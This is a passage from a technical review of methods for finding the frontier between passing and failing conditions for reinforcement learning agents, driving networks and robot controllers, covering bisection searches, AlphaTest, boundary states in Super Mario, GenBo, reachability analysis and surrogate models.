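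With more than two parameters, the frontier is no longer a line, so the tester has to fix all but two to draw it as one. Dobslaw and colleagues drew a border for dates this way in 2020 by fixing a year and plotting the changes between neighbouring days and months. Their method compares neighbouring points across the area of interest, which works for a function that runs quickly but is too slow for a car. Walking along a known border avoids searching the whole area but finds only that border, so a tester who began at the tight bends would never reach the loop around the pocket.

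## Frontiers in the environment settings of reinforcement learning agents

Researchers usually train reinforcement learning agents in simulators, where a tester can change the scene and also physical settings such as an object's mass, a limb's length, friction or gravity. These settings are also scenario parameters, but unlike the bends of a road, they usually stay the same for a whole episode (one attempt at the task). The agent often cannot observe them directly, so it can detect a heavier load, for example, only from the way the robot moves.

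The usual small example is CartPole, a simulated cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. The agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright and gets one point per time step. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. By convention, an agent solves the task if it averages at least 475 points over 100 episodes, so its average minus 475 can serve as a signed score.

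### A frozen policy and one setting

Suppose a frozen policy, one whose weights no longer change, was trained on a pole of length 0.5 and solves the task at that length but fails at 8.0. The frontier lies between the two lengths, and bisection finds it by repeatedly halving the interval, the same method that tightens a loose DeepJanus pair. The search below assumes that the policy starts to fail at 1.3. Each run is one test of 100 episodes.

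| Run | Pole length tested | Result | Remaining interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.250 | fail | 0.500 to 4.250 | 3.750 |
| 2 | 2.375 | fail | 0.500 to 2.375 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.438 | fail | 0.500 to 1.438 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 0.969 | pass | 0.969 to 1.438 | 0.469 |
| 5 | 1.203 | pass | 1.203 to 1.438 | 0.234 |
| 6 | 1.320 | fail | 1.203 to 1.320 | 0.117 |
| 7 | 1.262 | pass | 1.262 to 1.320 | 0.059 |
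| 8 | 1.291 | pass | 1.291 to 1.320 | 0.029 |
| 9 | 1.306 | fail | 1.291 to 1.306 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 1.298 | pass | 1.298 to 1.306 | 0.007 |

Bisection narrows an interval of length $L$ to a width of at most $\delta$ in $\lceil \log_2(L/\delta) \rceil$ runs. For $L = 7.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is ten runs, whereas a sweep in steps of 0.01 would take about 750.

Bisection assumes a single crossing, with the policy passing everywhere below some value and failing everywhere above it. If there are several crossings, the search still ends at one of them, but the tester doesn't learn about the others. The search above never tested a length between 0.5 and 0.969, so it would have missed any failures there.

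Bisection also assumes that each verdict is right, which is riskier for an agent whose average varies between batches of episodes. If the policy had passed by luck at 1.438 in the third run, the search would have discarded the interval containing the real border. Every later test would then have failed, and the search would have ended with a pair right next to 1.438. Rerunning both members of the final pair on new episodes catches most such mistakes.

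### Charts over several settings

Several recent studies of robust training chart frozen policies in this way. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) varies the mass, inertia, friction and torque of a simulated two-legged walker one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value in steps of 0.1. Above the normal value, the sweep takes five tests per setting. Bisection would take four, one at 1.5 and three halvings, and would locate the frontier slightly more precisely. At such a coarse resolution, the sweep needs only one more test than bisection, and it also catches pockets wider than a step. The study reports average reward, so a tester still has to choose a pass mark to turn its curves into frontiers.

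Changing one setting at a time can miss the frontier, as with the toy car's speed and bends. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored each policy on a 15 by 15 grid of two physical settings, each scaled from 0.1 to 4.5 times its default. Training had covered values up to 3.0 times the default. On most tasks, policies trained with the paper's method kept scoring well when one setting exceeded that limit, but their scores dropped sharply when both did.

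A grid of 225 points is practical for two settings, but five settings at the same resolution would take about 760,000. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, instead draw 4,096 random combinations of settings and report the policy's "coverage", the share of combinations on which its reward exceeds a threshold. The standard error of this estimate is at most 0.8 percentage points, however many settings vary. Coverage measures how much of the space of settings the policy can handle, but it doesn't show where the border between passing and failing lies.

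Curtis and colleagues also use the region of success while the robot is operating. Their robot arm has to insert a gear whose exact position in the gripper is uncertain. During training, their method learns a probability distribution concentrated on the conditions that the policy can handle. If the estimate of the gear's position is too uncertain according to this distribution, the arm gathers more information before attempting the insertion.

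Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, goes as far as writing the frontier down as a formula. The study maps a robot arm that picks up and places objects under a scripted controller, not a learned one. Kim fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula for the probability of success, to 20,000 simulated runs. The friction $\mu$ at which the arm succeeds half the time on an object of mass $m$ (in kilograms) is

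$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}.$$

For a 0.1 kg object, this gives a required friction of 0.43. For 1 kg it gives 0.82, although Kim's text states 0.62. Above about 1.4 kg, the required friction exceeds 1.2, the highest tested. The curve also depends on how Kim sampled the runs, because six other settings varied and half of the runs came from a region chosen to lie near the border. The arm succeeded in 64% of runs in that region and 33% elsewhere.

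Kim's 30,000 runs, including 10,000 on another arm, took under 14 hours in total on one graphics card. Kim also tested seven vision-language-action models on 68 scenarios, but all seven failed every scenario, so the tests could not show a frontier between passing and failing.

### Success after further training

A reinforcement learning agent needs only a reward to learn, so its developers can let it keep learning after release. In *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2022) therefore ask whether an agent succeeds under changed physics after training there for a while. They call this ability plasticity and measure it with their tool, AlphaTest.

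AlphaTest starts with an agent that has solved the original environment $E_0$. For each new combination of settings, it continues the agent's training three times with different random seeds. The adaptation probability $P_A$ is the share of these attempts in which the agent reaches a pass mark, and adaptation counts as successful if $P_A$ is above 0.5. The pass mark allows a 20% loss, so in CartPole it is 380 points instead of 475.

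The adaptation frontier is the set of pairs of environments that lie within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, where the agent adapts to one and not to the other. The distance is the average relative change over the $n$ settings:

$$\mathrm{dist}(p,q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|p_i-q_i|}{(|p_i|+|q_i|)/2}$$

Relative change has no units, which avoids the problem of mixing metres with kilometres per hour, but it works poorly when a value is zero. The relative change between a friction of 0 and any other friction is always 2, the maximum, even if the other value is tiny. The cart's default friction is 0, so with two settings and a threshold of 0.05, a frictionless cart can only form a pair with another frictionless cart.

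Training in a new environment can also make an agent perform worse in the original one, $E_0$. AlphaTest retests each adapted agent in $E_0$ and counts it as regressed if it falls more than 5% short of the original standard (below 450 points in CartPole).

Two volumes summarise the results. The adaptation volume is the share of the tested range of settings to which the agent adapts. The anti-regression volume is the share of the region where it adapts in which at least half of the adapted agents still succeed in the original environment.

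### How AlphaTest finds its pairs

DeepJanus can run 1,200 simulations for a car, but each test here requires several training sessions. Biagiola and Tonella therefore rejected evolutionary search and built AlphaTest around bisection. They explain it with invented results for CartPole with two settings, the cart's mass (from 1 to 10) and the pole's mass (from 0.1 to 4).

AlphaTest starts with the frozen agent, because testing it takes little compute, and doubles each setting until the agent fails. Suppose it fails at a cart mass of 2.0 and a pole mass of 0.4, which are 2 and 4 times the defaults. These factors set the step sizes, so the candidates are cart masses of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 combined with pole masses of 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 and 4. That makes 19 environments besides the original.

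The tool then picks candidates at random and trains the agent on them until it finds one where adaptation fails. Suppose the agent adapts at masses of 4.0 and 1.6 but never at 10.0 and 4.0. AlphaTest now bisects between this failure and the original environment, changing one randomly chosen setting at a time:

- It halves the gap in cart mass and tests (5.5, 4.0). The agent adapts in one attempt out of three, which counts as a failure.
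- It halves the gap in pole mass and tests (5.5, 2.05). The agent adapts in two attempts out of three, which counts as a success.

These two environments are 0.32 apart, which is close enough if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. For a threshold of 0.05, the search would need three or four more halvings. AlphaTest then repeats the procedure for each remaining candidate.

AlphaTest avoids most of the training by assuming that each setting has a harder direction. It therefore treats an environment as a failure if it is at least as hard in every setting as a known failure, and as a success if it is no harder in any setting than a known success. For instance, after the success at (4.0, 1.6), it records a success at (2.0, 0.4) without training.

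This assumption is stronger than the single crossing that ordinary bisection assumes, because it has to hold for all combinations of settings. It also means that some members of the reported pairs may never have been tested directly. The harder direction isn't always obvious. A longer pole was harder for these agents, but a shorter one falls faster and could also make them fail. When both directions are hard, Biagiola and Tonella run the search once in each.

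### From pairs to maps and volumes

When there are two environment settings, AlphaTest places its results on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. It fills each empty cell with the average of its neighbours that already have values, and repeats this until the grid is full. The adaptation volume is the share of cells above 0.5. A cell with two known neighbours at 0.6 and 0.3 gets 0.45, so it counts as a failure.

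The filled grid also gives a heatmap, green where the agent adapts and red where it doesn't, with the frontier as the line between them. One set of heatmaps compares three standard learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and SAC, on CartPole with pole lengths up to 4.0 and cart friction up to 51.2. None adapted to a pole of length 4.0, but all three adapted at the highest friction. With no friction, the DQN agent adapted to poles up to about 2.32.

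A second heatmap shows regressions within the region where the agent adapts. For DQN, it has an isolated patch of regressions at pole lengths from 1.20 to 1.76 and friction below about 2. An agent that trains there learns to balance the new pole but can no longer balance the old one.

Nobody can draw such a map for three or four settings, so AlphaTest uses t-SNE, a method that flattens points into two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. It then sorts the flattened points into clusters and trains a decision tree to tell the clusters apart. For PPO on CartPole with three settings, it found six clusters. The tree splits first on whether the pole's mass is above about 5.7 and then on friction. It never uses the pole's length, and Biagiola and Tonella conclude that length isn't crucial for classifying the pairs.

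The heatmaps show that length limits adaptation more than friction does, though a tester could easily misread the tree as a sign that length hardly matters. The tree describes how pairs on the frontier differ from one another, not what makes the agent fail. If the frontier lies at nearly the same length everywhere, length can't separate one cluster from another, however important it is.

### Three algorithms on four tasks

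Biagiola and Tonella ran AlphaTest on agents trained with DQN, PPO and SAC. DQN and SAC learn from stored past experience, while PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. The tasks were CartPole, Pendulum (swing a pole upright and hold it), MountainCar (rock an underpowered car out of a valley) and Acrobot (swing a two-part arm up to a given height). Each adaptation attempt could last up to half as long as the original training. The table gives averages over five searches with two settings.

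| Task | Adaptation volume: PPO | SAC | DQN | Anti-regression volume: PPO | SAC | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 29% | 12% | 27% | 95% | 86% | 76% |
| Pendulum | 3.0% | 5.0% | 1.4% | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| MountainCar | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 55% | 82% | 80% |
| Acrobot | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

PPO came first on three of the four tasks, but some of the differences are too small to trust. On CartPole, the standard deviation of its volume across searches was 30%, far more than the gap between 29% and 27%. Biagiola and Tonella's heatmaps also show a larger green area for DQN than for PPO.

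On MountainCar, PPO adapted to the largest region and also regressed most. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that DQN and SAC forget less because they replay old experience. On CartPole, however, PPO regressed least of the three, so replay can't be the whole explanation.

The volumes are comparable within a task but mean little on their own, because they depend on the range chosen for each setting. AlphaTest sets that range to four times the point where the frozen agent first fails, and the comparison uses the narrowest range among the three algorithms. If the range were twice as wide and the frontier stayed where it is, the volume would halve. Adding settings also shrinks the volume. PPO's volume on CartPole falls from 29% with two settings to 5% with three and 1.4% with four. Most of the four-setting map is guesswork, since AlphaTest trained agents at about 210 points and filled in a grid of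 6.25 million cells.

Biagiola and Tonella compared AlphaTest with a random search that picks a combination of settings and tests it and its close neighbours. AlphaTest found roughly four to twenty times as many frontier pairs in eleven of the twelve cases. In the twelfth, DQN on CartPole, random search found slightly more (6.6 against 5.8). Both methods covered a similar total number of points, but AlphaTest inferred 43% to 89% of its points without training, so its advantage per hour of training was even larger. AlphaTest's pairs were clearly more spread out than random search's only on CartPole and Acrobot, and not for every algorithm there.

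A search over two settings took between 54 and 120 training sessions and at most 3.6 hours. A search over four settings took between 570 and 990 sessions and up to 27 hours. Without the inferred results, the searches would have taken about three and a half times as long on average. These agents train from scratch in less than four minutes. For an agent that needs ten hours, 54 sessions of five hours each could take 11 days on one machine, though AlphaTest stops a session early once the agent adapts.

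Raising the number of attempts per point from three to five cut the volume's reported standard error by 48% on average and increased search time by 71%. The standard error formula divides by the square root of the number of attempts, so the extra attempts would lower the figure by 23% even if the results varied just as much.

### The frontier a deployer needs

In the CartPole example, the frozen agent fails once the cart's mass doubles to 2.0. After a short period of training, however, the agent can balance the pole with a cart mass of 4.0 and a pole mass of 1.6, which is 16 times the pole's original mass. This environment is thus well outside the frozen policy's frontier but inside the adaptation frontier.

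Anyone who deploys the policy with fixed weights needs the frozen frontier. The adaptation map would mislead them, because the policy would fail in many conditions that the map marks as safe. Biagiola and Tonella write that the heatmap shows the range in which the system is "expected to work once deployed", but this is true only if the system keeps learning.

A deployer who lets the agent learn in the field needs both frontiers. Just after the physics changes, the agent behaves exactly like the frozen policy, and the adaptation frontier shows only whether it will recover. Dropping a simulated pole does no damage, but a warehouse robot that suddenly gets heavier boxes would drop real ones while it learns. In the field, someone also has to supply the reward, which a simulator calculates automatically. Adding the frozen frontier takes little compute, because each point needs a batch of episodes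 instead of three training sessions.

The adaptation frontier also moves with training time. When Biagiola and Tonella gave the weakest algorithm on each task as much time to adapt as it had for its original training, its adaptation volume grew by 35% on average, and its anti-regression volume fell by 10%. A sensible test therefore allows training for as long as the operator could tolerate failures.

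Regression matters most when old conditions come back, as they do for a robot that alternates between full and empty boxes. One remedy is to store a policy for each set of conditions. Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, built an agent that detects changes in the physics, keeps unaltered copies of networks that worked, and reuses each one when its conditions return. They trained it on three versions of CartPole in turn, froze it, and tested it on five versions without telling it when the version changed. It succeeded 83% of the time on average, though it learned new conditions more slowly than PPO. This is a harder test of memory than AlphaTest's, which checks only the original environment after a single change.

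AlphaTest also starts every attempt from the same freshly trained agent. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained an agent on a repeating series of Atari games without resetting its weights, and over time the agent lost the ability to adapt. *AltNet* (2025) proposed adding a twin network to keep performance stable while the agent continues to learn. An agent that has already adapted many times in the field may therefore have a smaller adaptation frontier than the one measured before release. A tester can check this by putting the agent through several changes before running the search.

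## Moments in an episode after which the agent cannot recover

A frontier can divide environment settings such as friction, but it can also divide the states an agent meets within one episode into those from which it can still succeed and those from which it can't. A state is everything that matters about one moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. If a tester can put the agent into a chosen state, they can treat that state like any other scenario.

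No controller can recover from some states, while other states are unrecoverable only for a particular controller. Suppose the toy car approaches the 24-metre bend at 20 m/s. It can hold that bend only below about 9.8 m/s, and if its brakes manage at most 8 m/s², it needs 19 metres to slow down. No controller can save the car if it is still travelling at 20 m/s 10 metres from the bend. If its controller always waits until 15 metres before a bend to brake, the car is already lost at 50 metres, although a controller that braked earlier could easily save it from there. A failure that starts 50 metres out is therefore the controller's fault, but a test that starts 10 metres out can't be used to judge the controller, because every controller would fail it.

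### Finding boundary states by backtracking

Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, look for such moments in the video game Super Mario Bros., where the player runs through a level full of pits and enemies. They call a state bad if every policy starting there is certain to reach an unsafe state, in which Mario loses a life. A boundary state is not bad itself but has some action that can lead to a bad state. The last safe spot before a pit is an example, because Mario can still jump there but will die if he keeps running.

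Nobody can try every policy, so a depth-first search approximates the bad states. The search plays the game one action at a time. When Mario dies, it returns to the most recent state with an untried action and tries it. If every action from a state fails, it goes back further. It stops when it reaches the end of the level, and the path that remains is the reference trace. The boundary states are the states on this path where the search chose an action that led to death and had to backtrack.

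Their worked example numbers the states in the order the search reaches them. The search starts in state 0 and moves to state 1, where action *a* leads to states 2 to 5, all dead ends. Back in state 1, it tries action *b* and reaches state 6 and then state 7. There, action *a* leads to two more dead ends and action *b* leads to the goal, state 10. The reference trace is 0, 1, 6, 7, 10, and the boundary states are 1 and 7.

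The method finds only some of the boundary states. If the search tries running before jumping, it finds every pit on its route but misses places where running is safe and jumping is fatal, because it never has to backtrack there. A second search with the actions in the opposite order would find those places.

Chance can also hide a danger. If the rarest outcome of an action has probability $p$, the search has to repeat the action

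$$\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

times to see that outcome with confidence $c$. For $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$, that is 22 repetitions. But the 90% applies to one outcome of one action in one state, so a long search will probably still miss a few.

The search also used only two moves, running fast to the right and jumping to the right, so a player who can stop or turn back might get through some states from which the search found no way to survive. This matters less for most of the tests, because they start from states on the reference trace. The search survived from every one of those states using moves that all the tested agents have, so an agent that dies after starting from one of them could have survived.

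### Safety tests near the boundary states

A test replays the actions of the reference trace up to a chosen point and then lets the agent play 40 steps. The test fails if Mario dies within those steps. Tappler and colleagues run every test ten times and build three kinds of test suite.

| Test suite | Where the agent takes over | Tests per boundary state |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | at the boundary state | 1 |
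| Boundary interval | up to $n$ steps before or after it, on the reference trace | $2n + 1$ |
| Action coverage | after $k$ forced actions, starting $k$ steps before it | one for each possible sequence of $k$ actions |

Three agents, each trained for 80,000 episodes, differed in the moves available to them. The agent with only the two moves used in the search failed 10% of the simple tests. The agent with the largest set of moves, which included pressing up and down, failed about 38%. For this agent, the interval suite also found failures at two boundary states where the simple suite had found none. An agent may well manage a jump from the edge of a pit but misjudge the same jump a few steps earlier.

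The action coverage suite can be unfair to the agent. Tappler and colleagues discard a test if the forced actions always end the game by themselves. But if the forced actions run Mario off a ledge, he may still be falling when the agent takes over. The test then counts as valid, and the agent fails it even though no player could survive from that state.

The agents did best at the early boundary states, which they had met most often in training. On the game's second level, agents trained for that level did considerably worse, and even the safest one died almost every time at several boundary states. An average score alone would not have shown a tester where these states were. Agents that earned more reward tended to die less often, with a correlation of -0.7 between reward and deaths. But among the agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest earned the least. It was the only one that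 could run to the left, and since a test requires survival rather than progress, it may have passed some tests by not moving forward.

The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a cluster. It needed so little compute because the game has few actions and runs fast. Steering angles are continuous and driving simulations are slow, so testers of driving networks need another way to reach the dangerous states.

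### Altering a car's position, heading and speed

A simulator can simply place the car in a state. GenBo, Biagiola and Tonella's tool in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, does this on a track that the driving network already completes without trouble. Its search goes as follows:

1. It picks a state from a recording of an autopilot driving in the centre of the lane.
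2. It makes a slightly altered copy and runs the network from both states. If either run fails, it starts again from another state, after saving the pair if exactly one run failed.
3. It alters the pair three times in a row. Each alteration moves the car further from the centre, makes it faster or turns it further away from the direction of the road.
4. It tests the last and hardest pair. If the network fails from both states, it bisects the sequence to find a pair with one pass and one failure. If the network still passes from both, it makes the pair harder again.

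The network passes if it keeps the car in its lane for 12.5 seconds. The two states in a frontier pair may differ by at most 0.4 metres in position, 3 km/h in speed and 7.2 degrees in heading. In one pair, the car starts with the same position and heading in both states, but it stays on the road at about 24 km/h and leaves it at about 27 km/h.

GenBo tries 40 starting states with up to ten simulations each, for a total of at most 400 simulations, or about 80 minutes of driving, plus the reruns that confirm each pair. This takes much less simulation time than a DeepJanus search, partly because of the bisection and partly because each run lasts 12.5 seconds from the middle of a track, which is shorter than a drive along a whole road.

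Biagiola and Tonella tested four snapshots of one network from different stages of its training, all of which could drive two laps of the track from a normal start. They also placed other drivers in the states where each snapshot had failed. The table gives averages over nine searches.

| Network | Frontier pairs per search | Autopilot recovers from its failing states | Snapshot 4 recovers from its failing states |
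|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot 1 (least trained) | 10.7 | 100% | 98% |
| Snapshot 2 | 7.8 | 100% | 75% |
| Snapshot 3 | 4.8 | 99% | 62% |
| Snapshot 4 (most trained) | 5.9 | 89% | |

The autopilot column separates the network's own failures from hopeless states. Almost every state in which a network failed was survivable, so the network was at fault. The autopilot also failed in 11% of its runs from snapshot 4's failing states, but these runs are harder to interpret because the autopilot isn't perfect. GenBo found 1.3 frontier pairs per search for the autopilot, and snapshot 3 survived 18% of the runs from states where the autopilot had failed. A state is survivable if any driver gets through, but if every driver fails, the state may be hopeless or an untested driver might still survive it.

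A survivable state can still be irrelevant if the car never reaches it. Biagiola and Tonella require the car to start inside its lane, at no more than 30 km/h and at most 20 degrees off the direction of the road, and they argue that this keeps the states reachable. But their car slows down as it steers more sharply, and one of their failing pairs enters a turn at about 30 km/h, a speed the car might never have there on its own. The Super Mario tests have less of this problem, because the replayed actions at least prove that a player can reach the state. A tester could compare GenBo's states with recordings of the network's own driving and give priority to those close to states the car actually reached.

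### Retraining on the failing states

The failing states can also be used for retraining. Biagiola and Tonella let the autopilot drive for five seconds from each one and recorded the camera images with its steering angles. They discarded the recordings in which the autopilot left the lane, added the rest to the original 5,000 or so images, and retrained the network from scratch. They compared the old and new networks on eight tracks that neither had seen in training, with 100 runs per track. As a control, they repeated the process with pairs from a simpler evolutionary search, which alters one pair at a time and keeps whichever version makes the car drift further.

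| Network | Success before retraining | After, with GenBo's pairs | After, with the simpler search's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot 3 | 8.8% | 32.8% | 22.8% |
| Snapshot 4 | 18.8% | 32.5% | 19.5% |

GenBo's pairs raised the success rate by factors of 3.7 and 1.7, without any loss on the training track. The gains came from four of the eight tracks. On the other four, each network's success rate stayed at or near zero.

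It's less clear that the gains come from using frontier states. For snapshot 4, the simpler search found fewer than one pair per run and GenBo found about six, so GenBo's networks received several times as many extra images. The original images also came from an autopilot in the centre of the lane, so the network had hardly any examples of steering back. Recordings of the autopilot recovering from *random* off-centre states might have helped just as much, but the study didn't try them.

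Retraining also has erratic results. When snapshot 4 was retrained on the few pairs from the simpler search, its success rate fell from 56% to 0.1% on one track and rose from 0% to 41% on another. The reported gains are averages over nine retrained networks, which reduces the effect of this variation, but each "before" figure comes from a single network that may have done badly on some tracks by chance.

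### The set of states that lead to failure

GenBo returns a handful of states, whereas *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) computes the full set, at least for small systems. This set, the backward reachable tube, contains every state from which the system, under its controller, enters an unsafe state within a given time, and its border is the frontier for that controller.

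Their main example is a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from a camera image, and a simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centre line. If $p_x$ is its distance from the line, its margin at any moment is $l = 10 - |p_x|$. The value of a state $\mathbf{x}$ at time $t$ is the smallest margin on the path $\zeta$ that the aircraft takes from there under its controller $\pi$, up to the end time $T$:

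$$V(\mathbf{x},t) = \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l\big(\zeta^{\pi}_{\mathbf{x}}(\tau)\big)$$

Like the lane-keeping score, this takes the worst moment of a run. The tube is the set of states with $V \le 0$.

Working backwards saves computation. Suppose an aircraft that must stay within 10 metres of the line is 8 metres from it, then 9.2, then 10.3. Its margins are 2, 0.8 and -0.3 metres. The value of the last state is its margin, -0.3. The value of each earlier state is the smaller of its own margin and the value of the next state, so the first two values are also -0.3. Each state needs only one camera image and one steering command, because the value of the next state is already known. Simulating a complete run from every state would compute the same stretches repeatedly.

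Chakraborty and Bansal used a grid with 101 values for each of three variables (distance from the line, position along the runway and heading), about a million states in total. The computation took 6.5 hours, and they estimate that a complete simulation from every state would have taken 67.5 days.

A tester who wants only one example of a failure should still use random search. The hardest failure in the study occurs where the network mistakes a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line. Random search needed 145 simulations on average to find it, which takes under 15 minutes at six seconds each. But random search wouldn't show how far the problem extends. When Chakraborty and Bansal recomputed the tube for night-time, the region around this failure shrank because the network could no longer detect the marking. The tube grew in other parts of the runway where the centre line was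 hard to see at night.

They also computed the tube for an ideal system whose network always gives the correct distance and heading. The states in the real tube but not in the ideal one are failures of vision. Some states in the ideal tube may still be recoverable, because the ideal system keeps the same simple steering formula and a better one might save the aircraft. To find the states from which no steering could save it, the tester would compute a tube in which the aircraft steers as well as its dynamics allow. Reachability methods can do this too, and the resulting tube would come close to Tappler and colleagues' definition of a bad state.

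The number of state variables limits this method. For a wheeled robot with five of them (two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate), a coarser grid still had 24 million states. The computation took 6.5 days, six of them spent rendering images and querying the network. A sixth variable with 21 values would increase those six days to about 126. The toy car has position, heading and speed, and adding one other moving car to the scene would roughly double the number of variables. The method also needs equations for how the system moves, since Chakraborty and Bansal use the simulator only for the images. If the real aircraft responds differently from the equations, the computed frontier is in the wrong place.

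In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) replace the grid with a neural network that learns the value function from samples. One such network covers morning, evening and night under both clear and overcast skies. The grid could probably have covered these six combinations in under two days, so the network should help mainly when there are more variables. However, the frontier is now the output of a learned model, which may be wrong in places. The researchers use the failing images to train a detector that hands control to a fallback controller, and to retrain the original network.

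### Recoverability in robot manipulation

Because a vision-language-action model's result can vary between attempts, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, define the frontier by a probability. The recoverability of a state $s$ is the chance that the policy $\pi$ still succeeds within $k$ more steps:

$$\rho_\pi(s,k) = \Pr[\pi \text{ succeeds within } k \text{ more steps} \mid s_0 = s]$$

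The failure boundary is where this probability equals a threshold $\varepsilon$, set to 0.5 for the main check. A run of at most $K$ steps crosses the boundary at the first step $i$ where $\rho_\pi(s_i, K-i)$ falls below $\varepsilon$. The definition depends on the policy, so a better policy may still recover from a state beyond the boundary.

Measuring recoverability takes many repeated runs from each state, which is too slow for training. Chen and colleagues instead score each run by how far it gets through the stages of the task. For putting a block on a coaster, the stages are reaching, grasping, carrying and placing, with weights of 0.10, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.45. Simple rules, applied to the simulator's exact positions, determine when a stage is complete. A run earns the weights of its completed stages plus a share of the current one, and its credit is the highest total it reaches. If the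 robot grasps the block and drops it 60% of the way to the coaster, the credit is $0.10 + 0.25 + 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.47$. The credit also identifies the stage at which a run failed. For example, any failed run with a credit from 0.35 up to 0.55 failed while carrying.

To check the shortcut, Chen and colleagues took 192 failed runs, reset the simulator to states along each one, and let the policy try again 16 to 32 times from each state. In 78.1% of the runs, the shortcut gave the stage where recoverability had dropped below 0.5. Always guessing the most common stage would have been right in 52.1%. The shortcut's stage was too early in 14.1% of the runs and too late in 7.8%.

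The policy then trains on the labelled runs in simulation. Movements from the stage where a run failed get a label of -1, which makes the policy less likely to repeat them. Movements from completed stages get a label of twice the run's credit minus one. This is meant to preserve what went well, but a credit of 0.47 gives a label of -0.06, so the training slightly discourages the successful reach and grasp. If the robot fails to grasp and gets a credit of 0.2, its correct reaching movement is labelled -0.6. In the block task, completed stages get a positive label only if the run's credit exceeds 0.5, so the robot has to get more than three quarters of the way through carrying. Completed stages are always penalised less than the failed stage, and the training also keeps the policy close to real demonstrations, which probably limits the harm.

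The training seems to have moved the frontier. After it, failed runs crossed the boundary 31 steps later than before. Recoverability rose by 21.3 percentage points for states near the boundary but only 3.8 points for states deep inside the failure region.

Chen and colleagues then tested the policies on a real robot arm with three tasks: placing a block, sweeping a cube into a dustpan, and inserting a plug with about 3 mm of clearance. Each policy had 30 attempts per task in familiar conditions and 30 in unseen conditions, which had a different background, dimmer light from one side and randomised object positions. The table compares the method with PPO, which started from the same partly trained model but learned only from whether each run succeeded. Each figure is based on 90 runs, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

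| Base model | Conditions | Failure-Boundary Learning | PPO | Difference in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | familiar | 84.4% (75.6–90.5) | 81.1% (71.8–87.9) | 3 |
| π0.5 | unseen | 72.2% (62.2–80.4) | 67.8% (57.6–76.5) | 4 |
| π0 | familiar | 78.9% (69.4–86.0) | 77.8% (68.2–85.1) | 1 |
| π0 | unseen | 71.1% (61.0–79.5) | 65.6% (55.3–74.6) | 5 |

In every row, PPO's success rate lies inside the reported interval for Failure-Boundary Learning. All four differences favour Failure-Boundary Learning, which is some evidence that it is better, but the four rows together give it only 276 successes against 263 for PPO, in 360 runs each. If the methods were equally good, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in four.

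The comparison with the model before this extra training is much more convincing. Without it, π0.5 succeeded in 56.7% of runs in familiar conditions and 41.1% in unseen ones, and both intervals lie well below those of the trained policy. Practice in simulation clearly helped, but the evidence that locating the breakdown helped is weaker. When Chen and colleagues gave PPO the same stage-based signal, it reached 83.3% and 70.0%, one and two runs short of their own method.

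## Estimating the whole failure region from a limited number of tests

Someone approving a controller also needs to know how it would behave in scenarios that nobody ran, and an archive of frontier pairs doesn't cover those. A tester can estimate their results from the finished runs if similar scenarios tend to have similar results. The quality of the estimate depends on which scenarios the tester ran and how far that assumption holds.

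### The cost of a grid

Testing on a grid is a crude way to estimate the failure region. The tester picks a few values for each parameter, runs every combination, and assumes that every other scenario has the same outcome as the nearest one tested. With ten values per parameter, two parameters require 100 runs, which take five hours at three minutes per run. Six parameters require a million runs, which take nearly six years.

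Ten values per parameter are also too few. The toy plot covers speeds from 0 to 30 m/s and radii from 10 to 500 metres, so the grid points are 3.3 m/s and 54 metres apart. If the pocket of failures is 2 m/s high and 30 metres wide, it could easily fall between them.

Most runs on a grid also add little information. If the car takes a 300-metre bend at 10 m/s with plenty of room, it will almost certainly take a 350-metre bend at the same speed. A tester who can predict such results can use the runs for cases where the outcome is in doubt.

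### Predictions with an uncertainty

A Gaussian process is a surrogate model, which is fitted to past results and quickly predicts the results of untested scenarios. For each scenario it gives a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of a bell curve centred on the prediction. Its main component is the kernel, a function that sets how strongly two scenarios' scores correlate, given the distance between the scenarios.

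Suppose a tester drives the toy car at 15 m/s and, before any run, expects a score of 0 on every bend, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The kernel is $e^{-d/50}$, where $d$ is the difference between two radii in metres. The car then scores +0.8 on a bend of radius 100 metres. For a bend whose correlation with the tested one is $\rho$, the predicted score becomes $0.8\rho$ and its standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

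| Radius of the bend | Correlation with the tested bend | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m (tested) | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 100% |
| 110 m | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 87% |
| 200 m | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 54% |

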